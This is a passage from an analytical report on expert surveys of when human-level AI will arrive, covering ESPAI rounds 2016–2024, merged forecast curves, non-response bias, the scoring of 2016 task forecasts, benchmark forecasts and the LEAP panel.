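Merging the two questions accounts for most of the shift in the merged 50% date, because the median and the flexible curves on their own leave the separate 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL almost unchanged. Using the median instead of the mean accounts for much of the narrower spread. In 2110 the original HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve at 50%, so their mean is 65%, and a merged curve based on means would not reach 80% until long after 2110. A similar rough calculation puts its 20% date at about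 2037. With the median, the 80% date is 2103 and the 20% date is 2048. An analyst who merged the questions but kept the mean would report a chance of about one-third by 2048, where Adamczewski reports one-fifth.

He argues for merging partly because HLMI should imply FAOL. He also expects one headline figure to spread whatever the researchers publish, and thinks that having two lets people pick the one that suits them. To see which figure people use, he looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2024 preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but the imbalance fits the prominence of 2047 in public discussion.

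One objection to merging the answers is that the questions differed in their instructions and in what came before them. If these differences changed what people were forecasting, the merged date doesn't refer to any well-defined event. The equal weights are also a convention. A reader who thinks the FAOL answers are more careful, or that respondents misread the question, has a reason to choose different weights and would get a different date.

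Merging also hides the most informative feature of the results, the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Much of the disagreement behind the merged date of 2073 is between the two questions, although a single date makes the result look like a compromise between experts. The separate results should appear next to the merged one, because someone comparing 2047 with 2073 could otherwise easily conclude that researchers had become more pessimistic.

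### Dates beyond the questions

The 80% date of 2843 for FAOL fits the rest of the analysis, though it looks like a misprint. Adamczewski's charts show that a substantial minority of FAOL curves are still low in 2500. The mean can't reach 80% until those curves have risen, which they do very slowly.

That date says little about what respondents believe. The fixed-years questions about FAOL ended at 50 years, or 2073, and the median answer for that year was 10%. For half of that group, at least nine-tenths of the curve therefore lies beyond the last year they considered. Someone who gave exactly the group's median answers would have said 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Three standard formulas match these answers almost equally well:

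| | Gamma | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Chance within 20 years | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance within 50 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% date | 2181 | 2165 | 2252 |
| 80% date | 2304 | 2250 | 2644 |

The three curves are practically identical up to 2073, yet their 80% dates span almost four centuries. Switching to a curve that passes exactly through the answers doesn't help, because many such curves exist.

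The problem is worse for people who answered 0% to all three questions. At least 15% of the fixed-years group gave 0% for 50 years, and anyone who did so must also have given 0% for 10 and 20 years if their answers were consistent. A gamma curve that reaches 50% after 500 years and one that reaches it after 50,000 years both fit these answers almost perfectly. Which curve the program returns probably depends on where its search begins.

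In the aggregate, the fixed-probabilities group reduces this problem, because its members named their own 90% dates. Even in that group, the 85th percentile was 500 years, and probably no one has a considered opinion about the 2520s. The median is also less vulnerable than the mean, because it stays the same whether the lowest curves are at 0% or 20% in 2103, as long as they remain below the middle. This is probably the best practical argument for the median, but it applies mainly to late dates. For early dates, which respondents did answer questions about, the choice between the median and the mean remains open.

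### Showing the disagreement

Adamczewski is most confident about his change to the chart. He replaces the bootstrap band with shading that runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of all the individual curves' heights in each year. The shading covers 1% to 60% in 2048, and 25% to 100% in 2103.

He tried wider ranges, but a band containing 95% of the curves covered almost the whole chart. Showing only the middle half makes the chart readable but hides the most extreme opinions. The edges of the shaded area are not any one person's forecast, since different people can be at the 25th percentile in different years.

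The spread in a chart like this might surprise the respondents. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% answered "A lot", while 46% chose "A moderate amount" and 44% "Not much". But part of the spread comes from the questions, because the merged chart includes people who answered about different milestones in different formats. Adamczewski acknowledges that calling the shaded area the range of expert opinion is therefore debatable.

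Readers can also mistake the chart's fitted values for answers. Nobody was asked about 2103, but one commenter on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the reanalysis, took the 100% at the top of the range for that year as a sign that respondents were overconfident. Dan's answers include no probability above 90%, yet the gamma formula fitted to them gives a 98% chance of HLMI by 2103.

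## Surveys repeated from 2016 to 2024: why the date moved

In the ESPAI series, the 50% date for HLMI moved from 2061 in the first round to 2042 in the fourth. Survey dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, but these rounds used the same wording. AI researchers may have changed their minds, but the date could also have moved because different researchers answered, because AI Impacts changed its calculation, or because time had passed. These causes can move the date in opposite directions.

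### The four rounds

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | May–June | June–August | October | December |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% date, HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years away | 45 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| 50% date, FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
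| Years away | 122 | 142 | 93 | 74 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the fourth from Portfolio. In 2024 the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses. It analysed only 1,580 of the 2,052 responses, because it had invited the other respondents by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That must be an error, since the previous round had 2,778 participants.

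Most of the movement happened between 2022 and 2023, when the date for HLMI came 13 years closer and the date for FAOL 48 years closer. The wait for HLMI fell by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%, so the two changes were almost equal in proportion to the time remaining. Separate groups answered the two questions, so the agreement makes it less likely that an odd sample produced either result. In 2024 the waits fell again, by 25% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL.

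From 2016 to 2022 the dates for the two milestones moved in opposite directions, but sampling error could account for that. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016, so the curve could be too high or too low by up to about 10 percentage points. The curve rose by only 0.4 points a year between its 10% and 50% dates, so a 10-point error would shift the date by about 25 years. The delay from 2138 to 2164 is about that long, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more doubtful.

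For HLMI, the maximum sampling errors of the 2016 and 2022 rounds combine to about 8 percentage points, or roughly eight years, so opinion could have shifted by several years in either direction without being visible in the series. The later moves are too large for chance alone. The 2023 curve is at about 42% for 2042, 8 points below the 2024 curve, while the combined sampling error is at most about 4 points if the HLMI question went to the same share of people in both rounds.

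### What the passing of time does on its own

Suppose that researchers learned nothing between 2016 and 2023 except that HLMI had not arrived. Their forecast should still have changed, because the probability they had given to those seven years would have to go somewhere else. If F is the old curve and HLMI has not arrived by year s, the probability of arrival by a later year t becomes

P(by t, given not by s) = [F(t) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

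The 2016 curve reached 10% in 2025, so it stood at roughly 7% in 2023. Given that AGI had not arrived by 2023, the adjusted 50% date is the year in which the curve reaches 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.93, or 53.5%. The curve was rising by a little under one point a year at that stage, which gives about 2066, five years later than the original 50% date. The 2023 survey instead put the date 14 years earlier than the original, or about 19 years earlier than the 2016 forecast implied.

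Between 2016 and 2023, the 10% dates moved later, from 2025 to 2027 for HLMI and from 2036 to 2037 for FAOL, while the 50% dates moved earlier. The same calculation explains how the 10% dates could move later without researchers becoming more doubtful about the near future. Updating the 2016 HLMI forecast for seven years without an arrival gives a 10% date of about 2030, three years later than the date researchers gave in 2023.

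The 2022 and 2023 surveys were fourteen months apart, so the passing of time alone should have made the 50% date only about a year later.

### The same people asked twice

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues recontacted participants from the 2016 survey to find out more directly whether they had changed their minds, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress*. They also questioned a new sample of machine-learning researchers.

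| | 2016 | 2019 | Change in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people both times | 2062 | 2076 | from 46 to 57 years |
| Separate samples | 2058 | 2060 | from 42 to 41 years |

The forecast from people who answered twice moved 14 years later, while the forecast from the field as a whole hardly changed. But the group that answered twice was small, and Zhang and colleagues found that its shift was not statistically significant. People who agreed to a second survey may also have differed from those who did not.

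The comparison between separate samples has a different weakness. AI Impacts warns that much of Zhang and colleagues' data isn't comparable with its own because they reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. They asked the new sample about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The ESPAI definition requires machines to do every task better, and at lower cost. Zhang and colleagues kept the ESPAI term, "high-level machine intelligence", for the people they recontacted, so the change of definition probably affects only the separate samples.

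An easier target should have an earlier date. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues raised their threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks in 2018, the median date for a 50% chance moved from 25 to 50 years away. If the new 2019 sample had judged the original, stricter definition, it might have given a date well after 2060. If so, the field as a whole had also become more doubtful by 2019, but the change didn't show because the definition was easier.

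The 2022 ESPAI round is evidence against any lasting shift of this kind. It used the original definition and the same two venues as in 2016, and its date was 2060. Researchers could have grown more doubtful by 2019 and then changed back within three years, but chance movement in the small group's answers seems a simpler explanation. No similar group is available that answered in both 2022 and 2023, the important period. Its answers would have shown how much of the 13-year move came from individuals changing their minds.

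### Changes in the calculation

Portfolio still lists the 2022 survey's date as 2059, the figure from before AI Impacts corrected its code. A reader of Portfolio's article would therefore calculate that the date moved 12 years earlier in the 2023 survey, while Grace and colleagues report 13.

A one-year difference matters little, but mixing dates produced by different methods can be much more misleading. For the 2016 answers, Zhang and colleagues give 2058 instead of 2061, probably because they combined the curves by a different rule. Anyone who compared the 2016 median answer of 2057 with the next round's date of 2060 would conclude that the expected arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved three years later.

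Comparing the 2022 date with Adamczewski's merged date of 2073 would be the worst mistake, because it would make the series' largest shift to an earlier date look like a 13-year delay. The merged date belongs in the series only if the other rounds' dates are calculated the same way.

### From two venues to six

The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. In 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and a journal, JMLR. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace says AAAI and IJCAI are often considered "tier 1.5" and cover a wider range of AI topics. The 13-year drop appeared in the same round, so the new respondents are an obvious possible cause.

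Grace notes that the team got similar answers about existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, after the pool had grown. This is only limited evidence that the change in the pool didn't move the date, because two groups can agree about the danger and still expect HLMI at different times.

The added venues alone could explain the earlier date in 2023 only if their respondents expected HLMI much sooner than the others did. As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the 2023 respondents came from the added venues, and that opinion at the original two had not changed since 2022. Respondents from the original venues would then have given HLMI about a 40% chance by 2047. To bring the average up to 50%, the newcomers would have had to give it 60%, which puts their own 50% date at around 2040, some 20 years before that of the others. A gap that wide seems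 unlikely between researchers who work on related problems and often publish at several of these venues. The expansion can't explain the move from 2047 to 2042, because the 2024 round used the same six venues.

### Where the respondents had studied

A change in the mix of respondents could still matter, because opinions in 2016 differed sharply by region. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (a median of 28 years) and the United States (76 years). Both gaps are more than twice as large as the total shift in the HLMI date from 2016 to 2024.

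The next table shows how much the mix of respondents alone can move the date. For simplicity, it assumes that a sample contains only these two regional groups and that each group expects a constant chance of arrival each year, with a 50% date 30 years away for one group and 74 years away for the other.

| Share who studied in Asia | 50% date of the averaged curve |
|---|---|
| 30% | 55 years |
| 50% | 46 years |
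| 70% | 38 years |

A shift of 20 percentage points in the regional mix of respondents moves the date by eight to ten years, even if nobody changes their mind. An analyst could remove this effect by keeping each region's weight constant across rounds.

In 2023 respondents who had studied in Asia still expected HLMI earlier than the others, but by a smaller margin. The margin could have shrunk without the two groups coming to agree, because the combined wait had fallen from 45 years to 24. If both groups had shortened their forecasts in that proportion, the Asia group's wait would have fallen from 30 years to 16 and the other group's from 74 to about 40. The gap would have shrunk from 44 years to about 24, but the Asia group would still have expected to wait less than half as long as the other group.

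Response rates also differ by region. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, according to AI Impacts. If they made up half of the population, they would be about 42% of the sample. Correcting for this underrepresentation would bring the 50% date about three and a half years closer with the wide gap between regional forecasts in 2016, and less with the smaller gap in 2023. Grace also concludes that an unbiased sample would expect AI sooner.

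Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only about one in ten of those invited, so their share of the sample is three to four percentage points too low. Even if women's average estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2047 were 20 points lower than men's, correcting for this would lower the overall average by less than one point and move the date by about a year at most.

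### The people who do not reply

Correcting for region and gender can't remove the bias that would arise if people with different opinions about AI responded at different rates. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, one reader objected that a response rate of 15% left a lot of room for such a bias. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with an example of how large it might be. In the survey, 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. He calculated that if these researchers were three times as likely to take part as the rest, the true share would be only about 20%.

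His example concerns risk, but a bias of the same size would also change the dates. Dan's 50% date is 20 years away and Eva's is 80, and the average of their curves reaches 50% after 37 years. If people like Dan are three times as likely to respond as people like Eva, a sample with equal numbers of each would come from a population with three Evas for every Dan. The average curve for that population reaches 50% after 57 years, so the survey's date would be 20 years too early.

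Nobody has shown that a bias of this size exists, and Grace argues in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that it probably doesn't. Her arguments mostly concern the answers about extinction, and some carry over to dates better than others:

| Grace's evidence | What it implies for dates |
|---|---|
| About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end | Applies equally: few people left because of what they were asked |
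| The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" | Weaker: these words conceal the questions about risk, but suggest questions about timelines |
| The invitation offered $50 | Applies equally: money attracts people with no interest in the subject |
| People who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same median risk, 5% | No direct bearing: these people could still expect HLMI earlier or later than others |
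| People from Asia responded less often and expected HLMI sooner | Direct evidence, and it suggests that the published date is slightly too late |

Her best evidence on risk is the comparison with people who had thought little about the subject, because almost none of them would have taken part out of concern. The same comparison would be a useful check on the HLMI dates.

Skipped questions cause slightly more trouble for dates than for risk. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The lowest figure, 90%, was for the number of years until machines could do the job of an AI researcher. Even there, the missing tenth of answers could not move an average curve by more than a few points unless the missing opinions were extreme.

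Grace also points out that the response rate was not unusual. In an analysis of 199 surveys, the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A survey of AI researchers published in 2025 had a rate of only 4%. These comparisons show that the team did reasonably well at getting responses, but they can't show that the people who ignored the invitation agreed with those who accepted it, since other surveys may have the same bias.

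A constant bias would distort every date in the series but leave the trend intact. But the response rate fell in every round. It dropped from 15% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, so about a third of the people who would once have answered did not. Suppose that no opinions changed between those two rounds, and that the missing third gave HLMI by 2042 an average probability of 26% while the remaining two-thirds gave it 50%. The survey average would have risen from about 42% to 50% solely because fewer people answered.

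Most of the five-year move seems better explained by people changing their minds than by a change in who answered. Respondents disagree so much that two groups of them could differ by 24 points, but there is no obvious reason why so many people who expect HLMI late would have stopped answering within fourteen months. Still, the case is less secure than the sample size suggests.

Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50 and see how their answers differ. If a higher payment got many more researchers to respond and the HLMI date stayed the same, the worry about non-response would be much weaker.

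Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which even a perfect response rate would not fix. People who think AI has little future are less likely to spend years publishing about it, so they are less likely to be invited, and paying respondents does not change who is invited.

### Missing companies and old answers

The 2024 round probably also under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues, according to Portfolio's account. These researchers see new systems before anyone else, so their forecasts might be better informed, but they also have careers and often money invested in rapid progress, which might make their forecasts too early.

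Adding the researchers at these companies would probably change the published date only modestly, because the plain mean gives everyone the same weight. In an extreme case, the survey missed all of them, they would make up a tenth of the full sample, and every one is certain of HLMI by 2042. Including them would then raise the average probability for that year from 50% to 55% and move the 50% date about three years earlier. Their absence matters much more to someone who thinks they deserve extra weight.

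The age of the answers may be a bigger limitation. People responded in December 2024, and the results came out 21 months later. The largest change in the series, when the HLMI date came 13 years closer, took place over a much shorter period. AI Impacts calls it "an eventful fourteen months" in its summary of the 2023 results. ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models widely known, appeared during that time. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, and their views may have changed considerably by the time it was published.

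The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent, but it can't serve as a fifth point in the series. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The middle answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, more than ten years before the HLMI date from 2024. Some of that difference may reflect a real change of opinion, but the poll also set a lower bar for AGI and recruited its participants differently, including people whose papers had not been peer reviewed. The sample was so small that chance alone could change any of the percentages by up to about 10 points.

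The answers also show how tentative such forecasts can be. Of the respondents, 52.4% thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must have said both, so many of the early dates depend on a breakthrough that the respondents themselves thought was still needed.

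## The surveys' task forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can score the ESPAI's date for HLMI yet. The latest 50% date, which Portfolio gives as 2042, is still sixteen years away. Even the arrival of HLMI would be a weak test of it, because a 50% forecast is equally far from the truth whether the event happens or not. Checking whether a group's 50% forecasts come true half the time requires many such forecasts, and HLMI can arrive only once. The 10% date from the 2016 survey, 2025, has passed without HLMI, but that forecast gave this outcome a 90% chance. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

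The 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower tasks, and many of those dates were close enough to check within a few years.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI could do in February 2023. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the shortest period in the fixed-years questions, ten years, had not yet passed.

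The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading, well-funded laboratory could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Outsiders can't observe what a lab could have built, so Levermore looked for public results from systems that had done the task. He allowed a year for building these systems, so he compared the results as of February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, with the forecasts for five and a half years. By his count, AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

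The full wording made some tasks harder than their short names suggest. The StarCraft task, for example, required a program to win using video of the screen, so a win using any other input did not count.

Most respondents had not given a probability for exactly five and a half years ahead, so Levermore used the last probability whose date had passed, or 10% if none had. For writing simple Python programs, for instance, the median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance and 10 years for a 50% chance, so he recorded 10%. A straight line between the two points would give 24%.

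He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that didn't would score (0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average.

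The experts scored 0.21. To see whether they had been too early or too late overall, Levermore stretched and shrank all their dates and scored the results:

| Waiting times | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| As forecast | 0.21 |
| Divided by 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of change made the score worse, so the forecasts as a whole were not clearly too early or too late. The small differences in the table mean little, because under his rule a forecast changes only when one of its dates crosses the five-and-a-half-year mark.

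Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well, but their score before rounding, 0.2125, was barely better than the 0.215 a forecaster would have scored by giving every task a 30% chance. That flat forecast has the benefit of hindsight, since 30% is close to the share of tasks that AI had met. Still, the experts seem to have judged the overall pace about right and to have gained almost nothing from their opinions about particular tasks. Those opinions had some value, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks. However, that was a single random draw, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

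Filling in the missing probabilities barely changes the score. Levermore expected his shortcuts to have made the score 5 to 10% worse, but drawing straight lines between the median answers gives a score of 0.22.

The judgments about what AI had achieved matter more. Levermore originally published a score of 0.19, but it rose two days later when he changed two of these judgments. He now counted StarCraft as unmet and explaining a program's moves in a game as met. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, so its squared error was 0.25 either way, and the whole increase came from the other task.

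A commenter on *Scoring forecasts* also questioned the judgment on whether AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. Levermore had found a teacher who graded two ChatGPT essays as below average, and a history teacher he knew of gave another 5 out of 9. Counting the task as met would raise the experts' score to 0.24. If five more tasks with a recorded forecast of 10% had been feasible, which is the top of Levermore's confidence interval, the score would be 0.34, slightly worse than random guessing.

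### Early in some fields, late in others

The total is balanced because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. The next table groups the 32 tasks by field. The expected numbers come from drawing straight lines between the median answers and adding up the probabilities at five and a half years.

| Field | Tasks | Expected | Met, by Levermore's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers, explanations and code | 7 | 2.2 | 6 |
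| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Translation and speech | 6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Robotics | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mathematics, physics, songs and novels | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

AI progressed much faster in writing and coding than the median respondent expected, and more slowly in game playing. Levermore saw the same pattern and also judged robotics to be behind the forecasts, although three tasks are too few to show much.

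The shortfall in games may be smaller than it appears. If laboratories lost interest in Angry Birds and turned to language models, the task could have become feasible without anyone demonstrating it. Levermore calls his count conservative for this reason. Any tasks that became feasible without a demonstration would mean that the experts' dates were too late on the whole.

A new count would now be a much stronger test, because by the middle of 2026, ten years after the survey, the median 50% date had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks. By the same straight-line method, respondents expected AI to have achieved about 18 tasks by then. The ten-year period in the fixed-years questions has also ended, so researchers can check which question format was more accurate. For a song good enough for the American Top 40, the group asked for dates gave a median 50% date ten years away, while the group asked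 for probabilities gave a median of 27.5% for ten years. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore found that the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

### Four forecasts from 2023

In 2023 Grace and colleagues repeated the 32 tasks and added seven new ones, with about 250 estimates for each task. Six of the 39 tasks had 50% dates more than ten years away, and four of those six show how differently such forecasts may turn out:

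| Task | 50% date | What the wording requires | Rough chance by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire a house | 2040 (17 years) | Physically install the wiring in a new home from a one-sentence instruction and information about the house | 11% |
| Machine-learning paper | 2042 (19 years) | Carry out a study and write it up well enough for a leading conference | 10% |
| Publishable theorems | 2045 (22 years) | "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems fit for top journals, and think of the theorems too | 9% |
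| Long-standing open problem | 2050 (27 years) | Solve one problem from a list such as the Millennium Prize problems | 7% |

The last column assumes the same chance of success each year, which only roughly approximates the fitted curves. None of these dates has arrived, so a task that machines still can't do in 2026 is no evidence against its forecast. An early success would be more informative. If the four tasks were independent, machines would have only about a 5% chance of managing at least two by 2026. The tasks are related, since the same advance could produce both theorems and papers, but two early successes would still suggest that the dates were too late.

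A single solution would settle the forecast for open mathematical problems, but the other mathematical task is to prove good theorems "routinely", so one impressive theorem isn't enough. It is therefore odd that respondents put the open problem five years later, unless they thought that a machine could produce good theorems every week and still be unable to solve the most famous problems.

An AI company's announcement of a new proof does not settle either forecast. Someone has to confirm that the proof is correct. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every logical step, can do most of this, but people still have to check that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. Outsiders can judge how much help the machine had only if the company publishes a full record. For the theorem task, mathematicians must also decide whether the result is interesting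 enough for a top journal.

AI results on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were verified in different ways. The contest's coordinators certified a gold-medal score for a Google DeepMind system, while OpenAI announced the same score for its model based on marking by former medallists. Neither result is direct evidence about the research tasks, because olympiad problems have known solutions.

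House wiring is easier to judge, since an electrical inspector could check the work in an afternoon. But the machine has to climb, drill and pull cable through walls it has never seen, and a written test can't show that it can do that. Respondents expected machines to manage this task before any of the other three. If the pattern from 2016 continues, with text tasks arriving earlier than forecast and robotic tasks later, machines could write acceptable research papers well before they can wire a house.

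By 2023, respondents had begun to correct some of their earlier errors. Among people who received the fixed-probabilities questions, the average 50% date moved about six years closer between 2022 and 2023 for writing a bestseller, and five years closer for answering questions with no settled answer. The dates for folding laundry, assembling Lego sets and proving publishable theorems each moved by less than a year, although the margin of error for theorems was about seven years in each direction.

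### Benchmark forecasts that were too low

Benchmarks avoid many arguments about what counts as success because they produce a number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult competitive-programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the median forecast for 2030 roughly five years early.

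LiveCodeBench Pro keeps adding problems, so later systems may score lower on later sets, but the final result for the 2026 question can't be below 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. In September 2025 it had reported that experts and superforecasters also set their forecasts too low on three older benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

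Another forecast can be checked at the end of 2026. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time in METR's tests would be by December. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so each group's median was at least double the starting figure, with about eight months to go. METR added a new Anthropic model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so people who answered later may have known more.

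These benchmark errors agree with the 2016 results, in which AI completed writing and coding tasks sooner than expected. All four benchmarks consist of written problems, so the errors don't show that experts underestimate every kind of progress. A benchmark score also isn't the same as useful ability. Sarma and colleagues warn that test questions leak into training data and that developers optimize their systems for well-known benchmarks. Either could push scores above the forecasts even if forecasts of practical ability were right.

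### From task forecasts to the AGI date

If experts forecast that AI would write code and essays later than it did, their AGI date may also be too late, but errors on individual tasks are weak evidence of that.

One thing the task forecasts do show is that a large sample is no protection against a common mistake. Suppose that each respondent's error is the sum of a part that everyone shares, with standard deviation s, and an independent personal part, with standard deviation e. The standard deviation of the average error among n people is then

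√(s² + e²/n)

If the shared error s is 10 years and the personal error e is 30 years, the error of the combined forecast is 10.4 years with 100 respondents and 10.0 years with 10,000. Adding respondents averages out their personal errors but doesn't reduce the shared one. Nearly all the wrong forecasts about writing and coding in 2016 erred in the same direction, as would be expected if the respondents had all failed to foresee the rise of large language models. A similar surprise could affect the HLMI date.

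HLMI also depends on the slowest task. Even if machines can do 99 out of 100 tasks ten years ahead of schedule, HLMI arrives only when they can do the last one. Early success in writing is therefore weak evidence of when machines will do everything, and a delay in robotics could matter more than all the tasks AI learned to do early. However, machines that do most research might quickly solve the remaining problems, including those in robotics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about the argument that such a feedback loop could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years, and the median respondent gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. Task forecasts can't settle this, because they don't show how success at one task changes the speed of progress on the next.

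Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The group expecting it later was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. One year is a short test, but the result suggests that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to, so selecting the most accurate short-term forecasters would not have produced a single AGI date.

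A good general forecasting record doesn't settle the date either. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters put the 50% date for advanced AI at 2060 and experts put it at 2046. The superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, but in the same tournament their forecasts for the three older benchmarks were too low, as were the experts'.

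Grace and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and by Tamara Savage and colleagues in which specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects. *Forecasting AI Progress* calls technical forecasting extremely difficult, especially over long periods. Levermore mentions some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, but found none on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. He thinks the 2016 scores should make a sceptic trust the experts' long-range dates slightly more, which seems about as much as a test on 32 tasks can support.

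Past predictions of AGI provide another kind of check. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when they were made. This suggests that many people choose a date close enough to interest others but distant enough that they will not soon be proved wrong. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts, and current predictions closely resembled those that had already failed.

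Respondents to Michie's 1972 poll were less prone to this habit, since most chose 50 years or more. The ESPAI dates don't fit the pattern well either. A habit of answering "about 20 years" would keep the wait constant, but the average wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The 2024 figure is, however, within Armstrong and Sotala's window. If the wait is still about 18 years in surveys from the 2030s, the habit will seem a better explanation than it does today.

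## LEAP and Metaculus: conditional dates and curves drawn by forecasters

The ESPAI pays its respondents the same amount regardless of accuracy, and different people answer each round. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, pays extra for accuracy and surveys the same people repeatedly. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, lets anyone enter a complete probability curve and revise it later. A date from LEAP or Metaculus may apply only if AGI arrives at all, or may be a forecast of what other people will decide.

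### The LEAP panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly surveys for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

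80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a researcher who specializes in one type of algorithm isn't necessarily good at judging trends across the field. This is one reason to include superforecasters.

LEAP looks for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited scientists and contributors to leading AI models, whereas the ESPAI invites everyone who has published at certain venues. Of the 4,013 people on LEAP's main recruitment lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey, a lower rate than in any ESPAI round. The rate was 11% for policy specialists and 3.5% for industry. The other panelists seem to have come mostly through recommendations.

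Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for this by raking, a method from opinion polling. It adjusts the weight of each respondent until the sample matches the target group on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them roughly match. The largest imbalances were in two characteristics:

| | Target group | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
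| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Employed at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

Murphy and colleagues also counted anyone working on AI safety as affiliated with Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good. The weighting barely changed the results, which is reassuring about these two characteristics. But doubling the weight of the lab employees who joined doesn't correct the results if those who declined think differently.

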